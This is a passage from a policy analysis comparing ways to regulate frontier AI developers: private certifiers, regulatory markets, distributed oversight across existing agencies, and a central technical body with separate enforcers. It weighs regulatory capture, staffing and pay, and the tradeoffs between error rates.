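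Ball also objects that the regulator would know less than the companies and would find it hard not to defer to them. He adds that it would need advanced AI to oversee advanced AI, but government agencies are slow to adopt new technology. Congress might also underfund it. He points to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which in his view lacked adequate money and modern computer systems in 2025 even though both parties supported its work. Most of these objections apply at least as strongly to oversight spread across a dozen smaller offices.

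Instead, Ball would let the government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers that opted in would gain protection from some lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. His plan includes safeguards against certifiers competing by lowering their standards, but companies could still choose who oversees them, as savings banks once could.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a compulsory version. Clark works at Anthropic, so he has a stake in the outcome. Their system has four steps:

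1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a very low risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that result.
3. Each AI company must hire one of them, and can switch to another.
4. The government audits the private regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

The private regulators would compete on cost and convenience, but their licences would require them all to meet the same safety standard. Hadfield and Clark hope this would attract investment and engineers that governments can't. Elected governments, not companies, would set the goals. The government might have to watch five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies.

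They acknowledge that a private regulator might help its clients cheat to win their business, and that the system would fail if the government did not supervise these regulators. They cite as warnings the credit rating agencies before 2008, which had no formal government oversight, and the FAA's underfunded oversight of Boeing. They also concede that competition may not work if only two or three companies make a particular type of AI.

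That last concession matters a lot for frontier models because so few companies develop them. There might be almost as many private regulators as developers, and losing one client could ruin a regulator. Results are also hard to audit when the harm is rare. A government can count crashes involving self-driving cars, but a careless inspector of biological risks could have a perfect record until the first disaster. The proposal therefore seems better suited to common, measurable harms than to catastrophic ones.

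### What scattered agencies lack

One advantage of existing agencies is that companies already have to listen to them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that about a quarter of the policies it collected apply to a particular sector, such as finance or health. A bank that needs its licence will take its regulator's letter about AI seriously. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies disclose their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert interviewed for the study.

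Under distributed oversight, a bank regulator has authority over a bank that uses a chatbot, but often not over the company that built the underlying model. If that model has a dangerous flaw, ten regulators might each find a small part of the problem, and there might be none with the power to fix it.

Expertise is the bigger difficulty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the necessary knowledge probably exists only among the staff of the major AI providers, so regulators might have to require those companies to do the analysis. That would make information capture likely. The article also warns of overlapping and contradictory rules as regulators in different countries extend their reach to the same AI providers.

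Pay explains much of the shortage. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, compare base salaries for senior technical staff:

| Employer | Base salary in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000–175,000 |
| METR, a nonprofit evaluator | 200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000–422,000, and sometimes over 724,000 |

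If the EU's central office struggles to compete for staff, dozens of national authorities competing with it for the same people are unlikely to do better. The British figures are evidence that a government can narrow the gap if it chooses to, and doing so is cheaper for one institute than for every agency. Even Ball accepts that the British and American AI safety institutes hired capable people.

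Distributed oversight is harder to defeat politically. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (April 2026) reported that attempts to block state action on AI had repeatedly failed, even though the industry had allies in the White House. Companies that persuade one federal office to relax a rule may still face rules in California, New York and Illinois.

### Four designs compared

The table compares a dedicated agency, a unit inside a government department, an industry-funded body, and distributed oversight. Each entry gives a judgment, the case or study behind it, and how well that evidence fits AI.

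| | Dedicated agency | Unit inside a department | Industry-funded body | Distributed oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founding law** | Opponents can weaken the design. The Consumer Product Safety Commission at first had to invite outsiders to draft its standards. *Good fit.* | It can start without a statute, as CAISI did, but officials can then redirect it easily. *An AI case.* | FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed. Frontier AI has no federal equivalent. *Poor fit.* | Older laws may not reach the problem. The FTC usually can't fine a first privacy offence. *Good fit.* |
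| **Mandate** | It can concentrate on safety, as the NRC did until Congress changed its mission. *Good fit.* | The department may also promote the industry, as Japan's did with nuclear power. *Good fit.* | It may protect customers better than bystanders. FINRA mainly polices how brokers treat clients. *Fair fit.* | AI may be nobody's main job. Bank regulators neglected consumers before 2010. *Good fit.* |
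| **Expertise** | It may improve with experience, as electricity regulators seemed to. *Poor fit, because AI changes faster.* | Government pay makes hiring hard, as Gardhouse and colleagues report of the EU's AI Office. *An AI case.* | It can avoid government pay scales. FINRA has thousands of expert staff. *Fair fit.* | Staff know their sectors but lack resources, as Agarwal and colleagues found of state bank examiners. *Fair fit.* |
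| **Funding** | Legislators can use its budget as a threat, as they did with OFHEO. *Good fit.* | It competes with the department's other work. Ball cites the bureau that controls AI chip exports. *Very good fit.* | A big payer that can leave has power over it, as Washington Mutual had over the OTS. *Good fit if membership is voluntary.* | Companies can't attack one budget, but each agency may spend little. The TSA had one pipeline employee in 2014. *Fair fit.* |
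| **Number of firms** | It deals constantly with the same few companies. Australian agencies in that position prosecuted less. *Good fit for frontier AI.* | A large department doesn't prevent closeness. MMS staff accepted gifts from oil companies. *Fair fit.* | A few members could dominate. FINRA has more than 3,000 firms to balance them. *Poor fit.* | Many industries may balance one another, but the FTC still relied on Facebook's contractor for information. *Good fit.* |
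| **Appointments and removal** | One appointment can reverse its policy, as at the CFPB. *Good fit in the US.* | Its head may attract little notice. The July FRONTIER bill required no Senate vote. *Untested.* | Few outsiders notice changes on the board, as at the PCAOB. *Fair fit.* | A president can't dismiss state officials, even after *Trump v. Slaughter*. *Good fit in the US.* |
| **Conflict with industry** | A hostile start can bring retaliation, as at the CFPB. *Fair fit, because AI companies disagree about regulation.* | It can still be tough. OSHA imposed very large fines from inside the Labor Department. *Fair fit, because OSHA had unions behind it.* | It may be reluctant to exclude offenders. Many brokers dismissed for misconduct soon found work in the industry again. *Fair fit.* | An existing agency can overcome resistance, as Chile's did in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance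 in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. *An AI case, but a minor rule.* |
| **Outside checks** | Public reports from expert advisers can expose weak decisions. Congress imposed them on the AEC. *Good fit.* | Auditors exposed the TSA's neglect of pipelines, but compulsory rules came only after an attack. *Good fit.* | It needs a public supervisor. Hadfield and Clark note that rating agencies had none before 2008. *Good fit.* | Strict agencies can correct lenient ones if the law allows it, as with Irish privacy fines. *Good fit in the EU, poor in the US.* |

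The industry-funded body looks like the riskiest choice for frontier AI. FINRA benefits from having a federal law to enforce, a public agency above it and thousands of members. An AI body would start with none of these. Congress could provide the law and the supervising agency, but there are too few frontier developers for a membership that large.

In the United States, a dedicated agency now differs less from a unit inside a department, because the president can dismiss the heads of both at will. A separate agency could still have a purely protective mandate and its own budget line. A unit in the Commerce Department could start work sooner.

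Distributed oversight is strongest against the danger of a few people controlling everything and weakest on mandate and expertise. That weakness matters because the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared weak regulation, which a company can get without capturing anyone if the agency lacks the staff or authority to regulate it. On the present evidence, a dedicated regulator would probably be easier to capture, but distributed oversight would be more likely to leave frontier models without effective regulation.

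### A central technical body with separate enforcers

A mixed design tries to avoid both problems. A central body with well-paid staff would test models and investigate incidents, while other agencies with their own leaders and budgets would decide whether to act. Suppose the central body found that a new model could help criminals break into bank accounts. It would send the results to the bank regulators, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general at the same time. If the central body's head wanted to protect the developer from a penalty, he or she would have to persuade more than one enforcer not to act.

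Distributed oversight in the United States would have to include state enforcers, because federal enforcers who all answer to the president would be less independent of one another than they looked.

The EU already does something like this by splitting oversight between its AI Office and national authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues describe several weaknesses that would probably appear elsewhere too.

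The boundary between the two levels is unclear. The AI Office also handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but it needs national authorities' help to take coercive measures on their territory. Experts who studied 106 uses of AI could not conclusively place nearly 40 per cent of them in the law's risk categories. After an accident involving an AI agent, which acts with little human supervision, the relevant records may belong to several companies that answer to different authorities, and each authority might reasonably wait for another to act.

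Industry also has a large role in writing the detailed rules. The committee that writes technical standards draws most of its members from industry. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models, and more than a thousand people and organisations took part, but the law gave the model providers the leading role. Critics complained that several American companies had privileged access near the end of the drafting. The finished code often lets a company choose the safety measures it considers appropriate. These facts don't prove capture, since companies know their models best and flexible rules stay useful longer, but every enforcer has to work with standards that industry helped to write.

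Staffing is also a problem. The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, spread over six units with many duties besides safety. METR, which concentrates on a narrow set of risks, employed about 30. The experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone.

The mixed design also has a weakness that follows from its central idea. If all the enforcers get their facts from one technical body, capturing that body could mislead all of them at once. This would bring back the single official in the earlier example, who knew both secrets. The EU reduces the risk by giving regulators other sources, including a scientific panel, whistleblowers, members of the public and companies that build on the models. An American version could go further in three ways:

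- Enforcers could have the right to see the raw test results as well as the central body's summary.
- They could pay a second evaluator to repeat important tests.
- A strict enforcer could act without a lenient one's permission, and the central body would have to deliver its findings by a deadline.

Ireland's slow privacy investigations show why the deadline matters. All three changes would cost money, and giving more people access to test results would increase the risk that dangerous information leaks.

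### Choices that depend on values

Some of these recommendations would make sense to people who disagree about much else. Nearly everyone who wants any AI regulation wants officials who understand the technology and can check companies' claims. Publishing officials' contacts with companies is useful whether people worry that regulators will be too lenient or too strict.

Other recommendations depend on whether it is worse to approve a dangerous model or to block a safe one. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator approves 20 per cent of dangerous models and blocks 10 per cent of safe ones. A second regulator has the same error rates, but its mistakes are independent of the first's.

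| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator decides | 20% | 10% |
| Either regulator can block | 4% | 19% |
| Both must agree to block | 36% | 1% |

Someone who thinks a single dangerous release could be catastrophic will want either regulator to be able to block a model on its own. Those who worry more about delayed medicines or falling behind China may want a block to require both regulators' agreement. The figures don't show which concern should weigh more. They also assume that the regulators make mistakes independently, but two regulators who relied on the same company's data would tend to make the same mistakes.

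People disagree in a similar way about whether authority should be national or state. Uniform federal rules are cheaper to follow and give every American the same protection. State enforcement gives voters who want stricter rules a way to get them, and it continues under a president who opposes regulation. A regulator's independence from elected officials can also look like protection from capture or like a lack of democratic control, depending partly on who is in office.

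People also disagree about what the regulator is for. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the other goals included innovation, privacy, fairness and economic competitiveness. A regulator that worked only on catastrophic risks might look focused to one person and captured to another, who would see those risks as a convenient distraction from discrimination or lost jobs. Legislators can reduce that confusion by ranking the goals in the founding law. Outsiders would then also have a clearer standard for judging whether industry had pulled the regulator away from those goals.
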